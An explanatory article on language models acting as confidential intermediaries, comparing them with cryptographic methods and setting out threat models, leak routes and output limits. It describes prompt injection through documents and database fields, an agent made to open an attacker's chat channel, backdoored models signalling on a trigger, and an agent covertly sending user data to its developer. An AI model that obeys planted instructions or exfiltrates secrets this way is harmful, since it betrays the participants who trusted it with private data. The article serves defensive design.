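# Sharing secrets through an AI intermediary: what a language model can be trusted to keep confidential

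## What an AI intermediary does and what it replaces

An AI intermediary is a language model that receives private data from one or more parties and releases only a result those parties have agreed on. It suits people who need a joint answer but do not trust each other with the data behind it. Two research groups may want to know whether they are working on the same problem without showing each other their plans. A regulator may want to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted, while the business wants to keep the rest of its code private. A one-word answer would satisfy everyone in both cases, but someone or something has to read all the material to produce it.

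Anyone who supplies data or receives the result is a participant. A good arrangement lets each participant learn the agreed result and whatever follows from it, but prevents excess leakage, which is anything a participant learns beyond that. The result always reveals something. A group told "your projects overlap" now knows roughly what the other group is doing, and only withholding the answer could prevent that.

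### The older solutions

The oldest solution is to trust someone else with the secrets. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives the standard example in his March 2025 post *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*. Alice and Bob want to know which of them earns more, so each privately tells a third person their income, and that person announces the answer. A person can handle any question that people understand, including vague ones. But this person now knows both incomes, and Alice and Bob can rely only on that person's honesty, perhaps backed by a contract.

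Cryptography removes the human intermediary. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) defines secure multi-party computation (MPC) as a method by which parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and reveal nothing beyond its output. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two companies want to count the customer age ranges they both target. Each company writes its ranges as a row of ones and zeros, so a company targeting the first two of five ranges writes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The function is then written as a circuit, with an AND gate for each range that outputs 1 if both companies have a 1 there, and an adder that counts the ones.

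The first company then "garbles" the circuit by encrypting the output table of every gate, and sends the result to the second company along with its own encrypted input. The second company gets the keys that match its own row through oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives the receiver the keys it requests without revealing to the sender which ones they were. The second company uses these keys to evaluate the circuit and obtain an encrypted count, which a final key from the first company decrypts. Neither company sees the other's row. This guarantee depends on mathematical assumptions and, in some versions of MPC, on the assumption that certain parties do not collude.

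A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, 2026). For example, a business could in principle prove to a regulator that its database satisfies an exact rule. But the prover must already hold the secret, so a zero-knowledge proof alone cannot combine two parties' secrets into a joint answer.

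Both techniques require an exact specification of the question, which is hard to write when the question is about ordinary text. "Count the shared age ranges" is easy to turn into gates, but nobody knows how to write the gates for "are these two research plans about the same question?" Duddu and He give the example of two parties with lists of suspicious bank accounts. One list contains a shell company that routes funds, and the other contains a front business with pass-through transfers. A cryptographic protocol for finding common entries looks for identical or nearly identical elements, so it would miss this match, although any investigator would see it. Cryptography works well when the data are already numbers. *MIOPE* (Maat, Davies and colleagues, 2025) combined encryption with MPC so that a client could query several regression models without a trusted party to pool their outputs, and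 lost only a little accuracy compared with training one central model.

A language model is itself a long arithmetic calculation, so one could run the whole model under MPC or on encrypted data and let it interpret the text. Researchers have done this, but it is very slow. The first system to run a model of 7 billion parameters this way needed about five minutes for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 such systems and found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has stood at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. It projects that a model of 70 billion parameters would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long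 to run as it would without protection, or between two minutes and several hours per token.

That system takes two minutes to produce a one-token answer such as YES or NO, excluding preparation, which involves about 1.4 terabytes of key material per query. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before its verdict would need about 32 hours.

Zero-knowledge proofs have come further. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it runs a 400-billion-parameter model at about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor, with an overhead of roughly 72 times per processor over ordinary running. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that FlashProve handles stretches of 1,024 tokens, which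 is too short for many contracts and research plans, and by default checks a single token of the reply, which is enough for a one-word verdict. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers up to 16,384 tokens on models of around 30 billion parameters, but without the zero-knowledge property. These proofs show which model produced a reply, but the operator, meaning whoever runs the model's computers, still has access to the participants' data while making the proof.

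### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed in January 2025 to give the third party's job to a language model running in the clear, inside a closed environment. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The formal statement is the one that MPC uses. Parties P₁, …, Pₙ hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want the output

y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

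of a function F that they chose beforehand. The output should be correct, and no party should learn anything about another's data (beyond what y implies, one has to add, or hardly any useful F would qualify). In MPC the parties reach y by exchanging messages among themselves. Here each of them sends its data into the environment, a model computes y there, and only y comes out.

Their first illustration is the millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982: two rich people want to know who is richer without disclosing their fortunes, A and B. The two agree in advance on

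- a model, for instance Google's open model Gemma;
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise;
- input constraints: A and B must be 32-bit integers;
- output constraints: the environment may release the word "first" or the word "second" and nothing else.

Much of the protection comes from the constraints, because they are enforced outside the model. If the model malfunctioned and wrote out B's fortune, the filter would block the answer. The input constraint prevents a millionaire from telling the model to misbehave, because it allows only an integer. With these constraints, one answer reveals at most one bit of information, although a millionaire who could ask again with different figures would soon narrow down the other's fortune.

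Alice and Bob could compare their incomes with an ordinary program of a few lines, as a reader of Schneier's post pointed out. Shumailov and colleagues also call the millionaires' problem an unlikely application. They argue for using a model on questions that no short program can answer. In one example, research groups submit lists of current projects as free text and receive a single yes or no on whether they are competing. In another, a regulator and a business agree on a prompt that asks for YES only if the business stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a breach. The model reads the code and the database and gives both sides the answer.

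Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for such an environment to stand in for a trusted third party. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The environment must have explicit information flow control, meaning fixed rules for what may enter and leave, and a way for participants to verify that the right model, prompt and constraints are in force. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. As an example, they imagine a model built into a chip. The participants X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, give it only memory that loses its contents without power, place it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and allow it to output only a number from 1 to 10. A practical version would use the kind of sealed hardware that cloud providers already rent out. Shumailov and colleagues considered all three requirements only partly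 achievable at the time.

| Method | Questions it can answer | Who reads the data | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human third party | Anything a person can judge | The third party | That person's honesty |
| MPC | Functions that someone can write as a circuit | Only the owner of each input | Mathematical assumptions, sometimes also non-collusion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Exact statements about data the prover holds | The prover | Mathematical assumptions |
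| AI intermediary | Anything the model can judge reliably | The model, and anyone able to look inside its environment | The model's capability and trustworthiness, and the isolation of its environment |

### Why the guarantee is heuristic

Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantees of their scheme "heuristic" and weaker than those of cryptography. One reason is that privacy and correctness depend on assumptions about a model and a machine, rather than on a proof as in MPC. Better engineering could strengthen those assumptions, but it cannot remove the second reason. A proof of correctness needs an exact function F to compare the output with, and a prompt in ordinary language does not define one. Two reasonable people can disagree about whether two projects "overlap", so no one can prove that a model has judged this correctly.

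Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model of the time, did poorly in their own test of capability. The test used graph three-colouring, a classic problem from the zero-knowledge literature, in which each node gets one of three colours and no two connected nodes may share one. They generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes and asked the model whether a given colouring was valid. It was right in 35% of cases. Its YES answers were right 83% of the time (precision), but it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings (recall).

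The precision is less reassuring than Shumailov and colleagues took it to be. The three figures together imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so a program that always printed YES would have reached 73% on both accuracy and precision. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, since it asked for colours numbered 1 to 3 but gave an example numbered 0 to 2. The researchers also found that models more often wrote correct code for the check than performed it correctly themselves, which is a good argument for using code for the parts of a task that require exactness.

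This is now out of date. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, by 2026, AI had taken 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone. Capability is no longer the requirement in doubt for a check of the size that Gemini-1.5-Flash failed.

The intermediary must still be trustworthy. Schneier responded warmly to the proposal. He imagined Alice and Bob asking a model questions such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment, and thought it reasonable for them to trust it because they can test it in their own laboratory as often as they like. They can also delete it after use, unlike a human confidant. He also called the idea "mostly science fiction" as of that March.

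A working version now exists, and its results suggest that Alice and Bob could not rely on ordinary questions to reveal leaks. Duddu and He ran three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside sealed hardware and let outsiders ask questions about a document that contained sensitive names, places and dates. At most 2% of answers to ordinary questions disclosed any of these details. When the questions were designed to extract them, 57% to 100% of answers did, depending on the model.

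Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites any that reveal sensitive information. Disclosure under the same hostile questions fell to between 1% and 3%. The true figure may be higher, because they counted only the sensitive items that an automatic detector had marked beforehand. They also allowed free-text answers. A filter that passes only YES or NO would have prevented the models from copying names into their answers, but most of the questions could not have been answered that way.

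### The context window, and what a model remembers

Schneier's remark about deleting the model touches on something that newcomers often get wrong, namely where a secret sits after a participant has handed it over. When a language model writes an answer, all the text it has before it makes up its context window: the prompt, the participants' documents, and the part of the answer already written. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula. The model computes

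P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁ … tₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

This loop doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the next call starts from the same weights and whatever text its context window contains. A chat service seems to remember a conversation because the software around the model stores it and puts it back into the context window with every new message. That software may also write logs, keep notes about a user for later sessions, or save conversations for training a future model. Deleting the model, as Schneier suggests, would not delete the incomes, because the weights never held them. Alice and Bob need the operator to delete the stored text and any trace of it left in the machine's working memory. Shumailov and colleagues noted that on the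 graphics processors of early 2025, clearing that memory reliably could mean switching the power off and on again.

In this formula, the next token depends on every token in the context window, whoever supplied it. If Alice's business plan and Bob's question are in the same window, the reply to Bob can draw on any line of the plan, and Bob's wording can influence how the model uses it. The model has no internal barrier between the two, so the system around it has to provide any separation.

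### Three arrangements

How much that matters depends on who shares a context window with whom, and real systems differ here.

A single neutral model, like the one Shumailov and colleagues propose, takes in every party's data and serves no side. In the simplest design, all the secrets are in one context window, and only the output constraints prevent participants from learning them. A neutral model can also work with the parties separately. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI mediator that talks privately with each negotiator before they meet. In two studies based on a dispute between roommates, people prepared by the AI rated their preparation about as highly as people prepared by professional human mediators. These ratings suggest that the mediator is useful, but they don't measure how well it kept confidences.

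Alternatively, each party sends its own agent, a model that acts on that party's behalf. In the design of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), each agent's prompt contains its own side's private valuations, and the agent sees nothing of the other side except its messages. A secret gets out only if its owner's agent writes it into a message, and a program between the two agents rejects messages that break the agreed protocol. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) deals with a variant in which both agents run inside one sealed environment and may show each other everything, such as an unpatented invention, because no raw data can leave. The buyer's agent does learn the secret, but the environment protects it by containing both agents and strictly limiting what is released.

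A single assistant shared by several people, such as a company assistant with access to everyone's files, is the most familiar arrangement and probably also the hardest to secure. Each user asks their own questions, rather than a joint one agreed with the others, and what the assistant may say depends on who is asking. Duddu and He tested a strict version, in which one party supplies a database and each of the others should learn only the answer to its own query. Everyday shared assistants are less strict, and people often want them to remember earlier work, which means giving up the statelessness that the 2025 proposal relied on.

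## Listing who could learn the secret, and by what route

A threat model lists who might learn a secret, what each party can see and change, and by what route the secret could reach them. It should be written before anyone chooses safeguards, because a safeguard against one adversary may do nothing against another. For example, if a model may answer only YES or NO, a rival cannot read a business plan in its answers, but the company that runs the computers can still open the plan.

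### Comparing the system with an ideal third party

Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement in which every participant hands its data to a third party whom nobody can corrupt. The third party computes the result, gives it to those entitled to it, and reveals nothing else. A real protocol is secure if no adversary can do more harm in it than in the imaginary arrangement. Anything extra that an adversary learns from the real protocol is excess leakage.

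The formal version makes this precise. Let x be the adversary's own data, y the agreed result, and V everything the adversary observes in the real system. The system is private against this adversary if some program S, called a simulator, can imitate those observations from the data and the result alone:

S(x, y) ≈ V,

where ≈ means that nobody can tell the two apart in practice. If a program that has only x and y can produce V, then V contained nothing further about anyone's secrets. For an adversary who should not receive the result at all, S has to manage without y.

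Nobody can yet prove such a statement about a language model, but the comparison is still useful for asking whether what an adversary observes reveals more than they were meant to learn. Suppose a model always takes two seconds to answer NO and five to answer YES. A recipient who times it learns nothing new, because the answer already implies the delay. But someone watching the network can work out the answer from the delay, even though they were not supposed to get it. If the delay also grows with the number of customer records, the recipient learns something about that number too.

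Even an ideal third party accepts whatever data it receives, so a participant can lie about their income. It also answers harmful questions. For example, if two people ask for the average of their salaries, each can double it and subtract their own to get the other's. The participants have to deal with both problems when they choose the question.

### The adversaries

An honest-but-curious adversary follows the rules but studies everything it receives, while a malicious one sends whatever serves its purpose. Cryptographers also describe a covert adversary, who cheats only when detection is unlikely, which probably describes many companies with contracts and reputations to lose. Duddu and He plan for both curious and malicious participants, and assume that attackers know the defence and adapt each query to the previous replies. That assumption is sensible when the participants have agreed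 on an open model, because anyone who can test the model in private can also practise attacks on it, a drawback Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge.

Another participant sees its own data and the answers it receives. It can alter its data and often its questions, and becomes an active attacker when it words them to mislead the model. Shared assistants are especially exposed. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that training data normally contain a single user, and that chat software merges several people's messages into one user's turn, with names attached as ordinary text. The model therefore has no built-in way to represent who may know what. In one of their tests, a model controlled access to resources such as a salary database, which was open to a personnel director but not to an engineer, and some users falsely claimed to have permission.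 Across the 26 models they tested, privacy violations increased as conversations continued.

Participants who collude can combine their data and answers. If three colleagues learn their average salary, none alone can work out another's, but any two can subtract their own salaries from three times the average and get the third. Software cannot stop two people from talking, so the designer has to consider what the largest group that might plausibly collude could infer.

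The recipient of the result, such as a regulator, may have supplied no data. The recipient sees the answer and usually influences the question. A curious recipient draws inferences from one answer, while an active one rewords the question and asks again.

An outsider whose document the model reads, such as a job applicant or the owner of a web page, cannot at first see the other data. The outsider controls only the document, but can put instructions in it that the model may follow (prompt injection). *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) classes this outsider as a weak adversary because they have no direct access to the system. They can still do serious harm if the model can send data out.

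On an ordinary server, the operator can read the participants' documents, the model's reasoning and the answer. The operator can also change the prompt, substitute another model, keep copies or withhold the result. Participants can't detect an operator who only reads. Duddu and He therefore treat the server as untrusted and run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a running program and its data from the machine's owner. Participants then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

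Companies that relay messages between the user and the model can also learn the secret. Many programs reach models through a router, a service that offers several providers' models through one connection. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router holds the full readable text of every prompt, reply and tool call while it handles the request. It can also change a tool call on the way back, and a coding agent will then run the altered command with its user's permissions. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routers in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused login credentials that passed through them. These figures cover active interference, and a tester would find little evidence of a router that only kept copies of the text.

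The developer acts before any participant arrives. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) distinguishes several parties who could tamper with a model during its development. A stranger can post poisoned text in public and hope that a developer collects it for training. An insider has access to some of the data, code or weights, and the developing organisation controls everything. In one of the paper's examples, a developer's agent secretly sends users' data back to the developer. Without such a connection, a developer doesn't see the secret but can still influence the answer.

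Published designs each leave out some of these adversaries. El Yagoubi and colleagues exclude infrastructure administrators and attacks on training. Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks on the hardware. Shumailov and colleagues assume someone has already checked the model for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Anyone who adopts one of these designs must defend against the excluded adversaries by other means or knowingly accept the risk.

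### The routes

Most obviously, the model may state the secret. It may copy the exact words, but it may also translate them, describe the secret or spell it out letter by letter, and a filter that searches for the exact words will miss these other forms. Less obviously, harmless text may carry a trace of the secret. The order of a list or the choice between two synonyms may depend on the secret even though no sentence mentions it.

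Tool calls send data out before the model gives its final answer. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) tests two ways tool use can leak sensitive text. The model may put the text into its request to a tool, or the tool's response may contain sensitive text that the system later repeats to an attacker. If an assistant searches the web for a client's unpublished invention, the search company receives the description in the query, regardless of what the assistant then tells its user.

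Logs, stored memory and messages between agents also hold copies of secrets. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of a scheduling agent whose appointment confirmation contained no private details, but which had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. They then measured how often such leaks occurred in nearly 5,000 runs with five models. Protected data appeared in 27.2% of final answers from multi-agent systems, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one of these places contained protected data in 68.9% of runs.

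Checking only final answers missed about 61% of the runs with a violation, which is worse than the 41.7% that El Yagoubi and colleagues report. Their figure is a share of all runs, found by subtracting the 27.2% with a violation in the final answer from the 68.9% with a violation anywhere. However, they counted protected data in an internal message as a violation whether or not an adversary could read it. Inside a sealed environment that erases its memory, such a message might reach nobody. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024, so current rates may differ.

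Side channels are by-products of the computation that reveal information. Duddu and He point out that longer answers take longer to write, so when several parties ask what their lists have in common, the delay can reveal how many items they share. Their system hides this by always generating the same number of tokens, with padding after the answer. Encryption alone doesn't hide such patterns. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how someone watching the network can infer a prompt's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets.

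Another customer of the same service may also be able to learn the secret by timing replies. Many services store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply start sooner. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains how an attacker can submit guesses, measure the delay and reconstruct a stored prompt piece by piece. This works only if customers share the stored calculations.

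The last route is tampering with the model's weights. Someone who has done this can make the model release a secret through any of the other routes, or give a false answer when a particular name appears.

The table matches the adversaries with their likeliest routes. Attestation here means a signed statement from the hardware saying which program it is running.

| Adversary | Likeliest routes | Type of measure |
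|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Explicit statement, traces in the answer | Output constraint, separate context windows |
| Colluding participants | Combined data and answers | One limit on answers for the whole group |
| Recipient of the result | Repeated or reworded questions | Fixed question, limit on the number of runs |
| Outsider with a document | Injected instructions, then a tool call | Code that blocks outgoing calls once the model has read secrets |
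| Operator | Working memory, logs, a changed prompt or model | TEE and attestation, or a contract and audits |
| Router or network observer | Readable text at the router, packet size and timing | Encryption that ends inside the TEE, replies of fixed size and timing |
| Another customer | Timing of a shared store | Separate store for each customer |
| Developer | Altered weights, software that sends data home | Tests of the model, no network access |

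### The regulator's YES or NO

In the regulator example, one good rule can cover much of this table. The model can read but not change the firm's code and database, and it may output only YES or NO on whether the firm stores personal data dangerously. In Shumailov and colleagues' version, both sides receive a notification only if the answer is YES.

An ideal third party would tell the firm and the regulator that one-word answer. It would keep secret the firm's code, its customers' data and the location of any weakness. It would also keep the answer from everyone else, because criminals could learn from a YES that the firm is worth attacking.

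| Adversary | What it could do here | Does the YES/NO rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, one run | Look for code or customer data in the answer | Yes, apart from what the single word reveals |
| Regulator, many runs | Change the question each time and narrow down the facts | No |
| Two regulators colluding | Combine answers to different questions | No |
| Firm | Supply a cleaned-up database, or comments telling the model to answer NO | No |
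| Customer who can write in the database | Plant instructions in a name or message field | Only in part: no text gets out, but the answer may be wrong |
| Operator | Read or copy everything, or suppress a YES | No |
| Router or network observer | Read unencrypted traffic, or notice that a notification went out | No |
| Developer | Make the model answer a different question | Only in part: one word per run still gets out |

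The rule stops the regulator from receiving a page of source code through the official output channel, however badly the model behaves. But the firm's code may still leak if the model can call an outside service, or if its reasoning goes into a log that the regulator can read. The firm therefore needs the model to have read-only access and no connections other than the official channel.

The rule also limits how much the model can output without controlling what the word means. Suppose a tampered model answers YES whenever a certain politician is among the customers. The filter passes the answer because it is valid, but anyone who sees it and knows the trick learns something about the politician. Text planted in the database could have the same effect.

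Sending a notification only for YES is a weakness. If an operator blocks the notification, the regulator hears nothing and assumes the firm has passed. Someone watching the network can tell a YES from a NO without decrypting anything. It would be better to send an encrypted, signed message of the same length at a fixed time after every run.

False data from the firm is a different sort of problem, because even an ideal third party would accept it. Duddu and He's system can sign a hash (a short fingerprint) of the exact input the model processed. This stops the firm from later claiming that the model was given something else, but it doesn't show that the database is the one the firm actually uses. The regulator would still need an inspector, or some other independent check, to establish that.

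### When agents cross organisational boundaries

The regulator's model stays in one place and answers one question. When companies send agents to deal with each other, the agents may open new routes to the secret while the system is running. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department and published in August, groups such deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may accept shared rules, or the agents may deal with unknown agents in an open environment with no common authority. Most arrangements in which companies agree on an intermediary belong to the second group.

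For each level, the framework lists risk factors, which are conditions that make failure more likely. It usefully supplements a list of adversaries but cannot replace one, because Reid and colleagues do not examine cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, which is what most firms will worry about first.

An agent may be able to add channels that nobody listed when the system was designed. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers at the security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot through it. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting an agent to a fixed list of services and treating any address supplied by the other side as mere text.

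Data that has crossed to another organisation is also very hard to get back, because the owner depends on cooperation, a contract or the courts, all much slower than the agents. Prevention therefore matters more than it would inside one company. One option is to give the agent placeholders for real names and figures, and have separate software fill in only the values the recipient may see.

Companies may also attach different meanings to the same word. If one company uses "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved a disclosure, and the other uses it to mean only that the software permits it, both agents can follow their rules and still release a secret. The agreement should define such terms, along with the result and who may receive it. Unequal agents add another risk, because the more capable one is better able to find a flaw in the other and exploit it over repeated dealings.

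Finally, neither company can normally inspect the other's agent or its logs, which makes it hard to find out how a secret leaked. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, with each organisation signing the record of its own agents' actions. But a log detailed enough to reconstruct a leak could easily contain the secret, which is why El Yagoubi and colleagues count logs among the routes for leaks. Duddu and He avoid most of this problem by recording hashes instead of the text. The hash of a short answer must also include a random value, because otherwise anyone could compute the hashes of YES and NO and see which one matches.

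## Deciding what may come out, and how often

In the regulator example, the YES/NO rule keeps source code out of the official answer however badly the model behaves. The strength of that protection can be calculated from how many different outputs the code outside the model allows and how often anyone may ask.

### The factor-of-k bound

Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures a leak by how much it helps an attacker guess the secret correctly in one try. Suppose an observer starts with a probability p(x) for each possible value x of the secret. The best guess is the likeliest value, which is right with probability

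V = maxₓ p(x).

The observer then sees an output y. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the system produces y when the secret is x. The observer now guesses whichever value best fits both the output and the earlier probabilities, and the chance of being right, averaged over all the outputs that might appear, becomes

V′ = Σᵧ maxₓ p(x) P(y | x).

Each probability P(y | x) is at most 1, so each term in this sum is at most V. If the filter admits k outputs, the sum has k terms, and V′ is at most kV. One answer therefore multiplies the observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most k. In bits, the leak is log₂(V′/V), which is at most log₂ k.

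The argument holds however the model chooses its output, even if the model is incompetent, tampered with or random. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) gives the exact maximum for any such system, log₂ Σᵧ maxₓ P(y | x), which is also at most log₂ k.

A YES/NO answer has k = 2, so it leaks at most 1 bit and at most doubles an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. This limit protects long secrets well. If the attacker had a one in a billion chance of guessing a password, the answer raises it to at most two in a billion. But if the secret has only two equally likely values, such as whether a firm is insolvent, doubling takes the chance from 50% to 100%, so the limit gives no protection.

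It is also an average over the possible answers, and a particular answer can reveal much more. Suppose there are n equally likely passwords and someone asks whether the password is "tulip". A YES gives the password away completely, but has a probability of only 1/n. A NO leaves n − 1 candidates. Averaged over both answers, the chance of a correct guess is 2/n, double the 1/n chance before the question.

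Smith chose this measure because the more familiar Shannon entropy can make a dangerous program look safe. Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to find a value. For example, two programs are each given a random 32-bit secret number. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last five bits. The first leaks about 4.2 bits by Shannon's measure and the second leaks 5, so the first appears safer. Yet the first reveals the whole number one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has only one chance in 134 million of guessing the remaining bits.

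### Counting the outputs

The number k has to include every output the observer can tell apart, including those the designer didn't intend as answers. If the intended answers are YES and NO, a refusal or a crash is a third output. If an answer may arrive in any of 60 distinguishable seconds, YES and NO become 120 outputs. "YES", "Yes" and "YES." are three outputs unless the filter rewrites them as one.

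The filter should therefore convert whatever the model writes into one of the permitted answers and release it at a fixed time. For refusals and errors, a third permitted answer, such as NO RESULT, is usually better than NO, which would sometimes be false. Adding it reveals little more information. Shumailov and colleagues suggest defining the permitted outputs by a formal pattern that an ordinary program can check, and running that program in a sealed environment separate from the model's.

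One of their own examples shows how easy it is to permit too much. They have a model compare two companies' customer age ranges and allow any decimal number as the output. With five age ranges, the overlap can only be a whole number from 0 to 5, so six outputs would be enough. A 32-bit decimal number has around four billion possible values, and each company's secret is a row of five ones and zeros, so a tampered model could put the other company's complete row in the digits after the decimal point.

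| What the filter lets through | Possible outputs | Most that one answer can leak |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 2 | 1 bit |
| YES, NO or NO RESULT | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 5 | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| One of 40 meeting times | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| YES or NO, in any of 60 seconds | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| Any 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text | about 10⁵¹⁸ | 1,721 bits |

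The last row assumes the 151,665-token vocabulary of the open model Qwen2.5. Each token can then carry up to 17.2 bits, so two tokens can encode a millionaire's 32-bit fortune. An ordinary reply uses much less of this capacity because it has to be sensible text, but nobody can say in advance how much less, and the wording may carry traces of a secret that it never states. The factor-of-k bound still holds for free text, but it is too loose to be useful.

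A form is enough for many tasks that seem to need free text. An intermediary that schedules a meeting can return one of 40 time slots, and one that reviews a contract can return the numbers of the clauses that need attention. The designer can calculate the limit on how much each form can reveal before anyone submits data.

Restricting the model's output, even to YES or NO, does not protect against an operator who can read the computer's memory, or against text planted in the data that changes which question the model answers.

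### The repeated-query attack

If each answer has k possible values, n answers have kⁿ possible sequences and can leak at most n log₂ k bits. Twenty YES/NO answers can leak up to 20 bits, which multiplies the chance of a correct guess by as much as 1,048,576, enough to find a random six-digit code with certainty.

In the millionaires' problem, with its two 32-bit fortunes A and B, one party could use all of this capacity without breaking any rules. The owner of A can find B by submitting 2,147,483,648, the middle of the range, instead of their real fortune. The answer "second" means that A is not the larger, so B is in the upper half, and they next submit 3,221,225,472, the middle of that half. Each answer halves the range, so only one value is left after 32 queries.

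Every answer in this attack is correct and the filter works perfectly. An ideal third party or a cryptographic protocol would leak B in the same way, so the participants have to prevent the leak when they write the agreement.

The simplest measure is to fix the inputs before the first answer. Each participant can send a hash of their data combined with a random value, and the intermediary rejects any data that does not match. This stops the search above after one query. The participants should fix the question in the same way, since a regulator who can reword it can continue the search without altering any data.

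When inputs have to change, as when a research group starts new projects or a firm's database changes every month, the participants need to limit the number of answers. Shumailov and colleagues describe a landlord who has a model inspect each day's camera recordings of a rented business property and report only whether there is serious damage. At one bit a day, the reports can reveal at most 365 bits a year, enough for about 45 characters of text. Monthly inspections would reduce the limit to 12 bits a year.

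When someone repeats a question about unchanged data, the system should return the stored answer rather than run the model again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a borderline case may produce YES on some runs and NO on others. Someone who can run the model a hundred times learns how close the case was, which the agreed answer was not supposed to reveal.

The limit must also apply per secret rather than per user, because twenty colleagues who ask one question each and pool the answers can learn as much as one person who asks twenty, and so can one person with twenty accounts. The same problem exists with ordinary text. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found that, in systems of several agents, an adversary can combine replies that seem harmless individually to learn sensitive information.

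The right limit also depends on how many guesses the attacker can test. Smith notes that making m guesses instead of one multiplies the chance of success by at most m. Suppose the secret is a random 32-bit number, the participants allow ten YES/NO answers, and an attacker can try a thousand guesses on a login page before it locks. The chance of success is at most 1,024 × 1,000 / 2³², or about 1 in 4,200. With twenty answers, the maximum would be about 1 in 4.

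### Differential privacy

Limiting the number of outputs works poorly for statistics, where people want fairly precise figures and many of them. Differential privacy instead adds randomness, so that no one person's data can change the probability of any answer by much. In the definition that Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if

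Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's entry. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can tell from the output which of the two databases produced it.

This means that an answer can multiply an observer's odds for any claim about that person, compared with any alternative, by at most e^ε, even if the observer already knows everyone else's data. Alvim and colleagues also show that if a person's entry has v equally likely values, the chance of guessing it rises from 1/v to at most e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε).

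| ε | Odds multiply by at most | A 50% chance becomes at most | A 1% chance becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The values of ε add up over repeated answers, so ten answers at 0.1 give the protection in the row for 1.

How much accuracy is lost depends on how many people the answer covers. Suppose salaries range from 0 to 200,000. One salary can change the average for 10,000 employees by at most 20, and the standard method at ε = 1 adds random noise with an average size of 20, which hardly matters. For the three colleagues whose average let any two of them work out the third's salary, the noise would average about 67,000 in size and make the answer useless.

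Differential privacy works even worse for a verdict on a single firm. If the firm's whole database counts as one entry and errors are equally likely in both directions, a YES/NO answer at ε = 1 has to be false 27% of the time, which is too often for a regulator to accept. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups, but not most of the joint decisions people would give to an AI intermediary.

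Differential privacy does not replace a limit on which outputs are possible. Alvim and colleagues show that it bounds how much can leak about a whole database, but the bound grows with the number of people. For 100 people with a two-valued entry each, ε = 1 allows a leak of up to 55 bits in total. If the procedure can produce only two outputs, the total stays below 1 bit. A YES/NO filter alone, however, gives no differential privacy, because a single person's entry may decide the answer.

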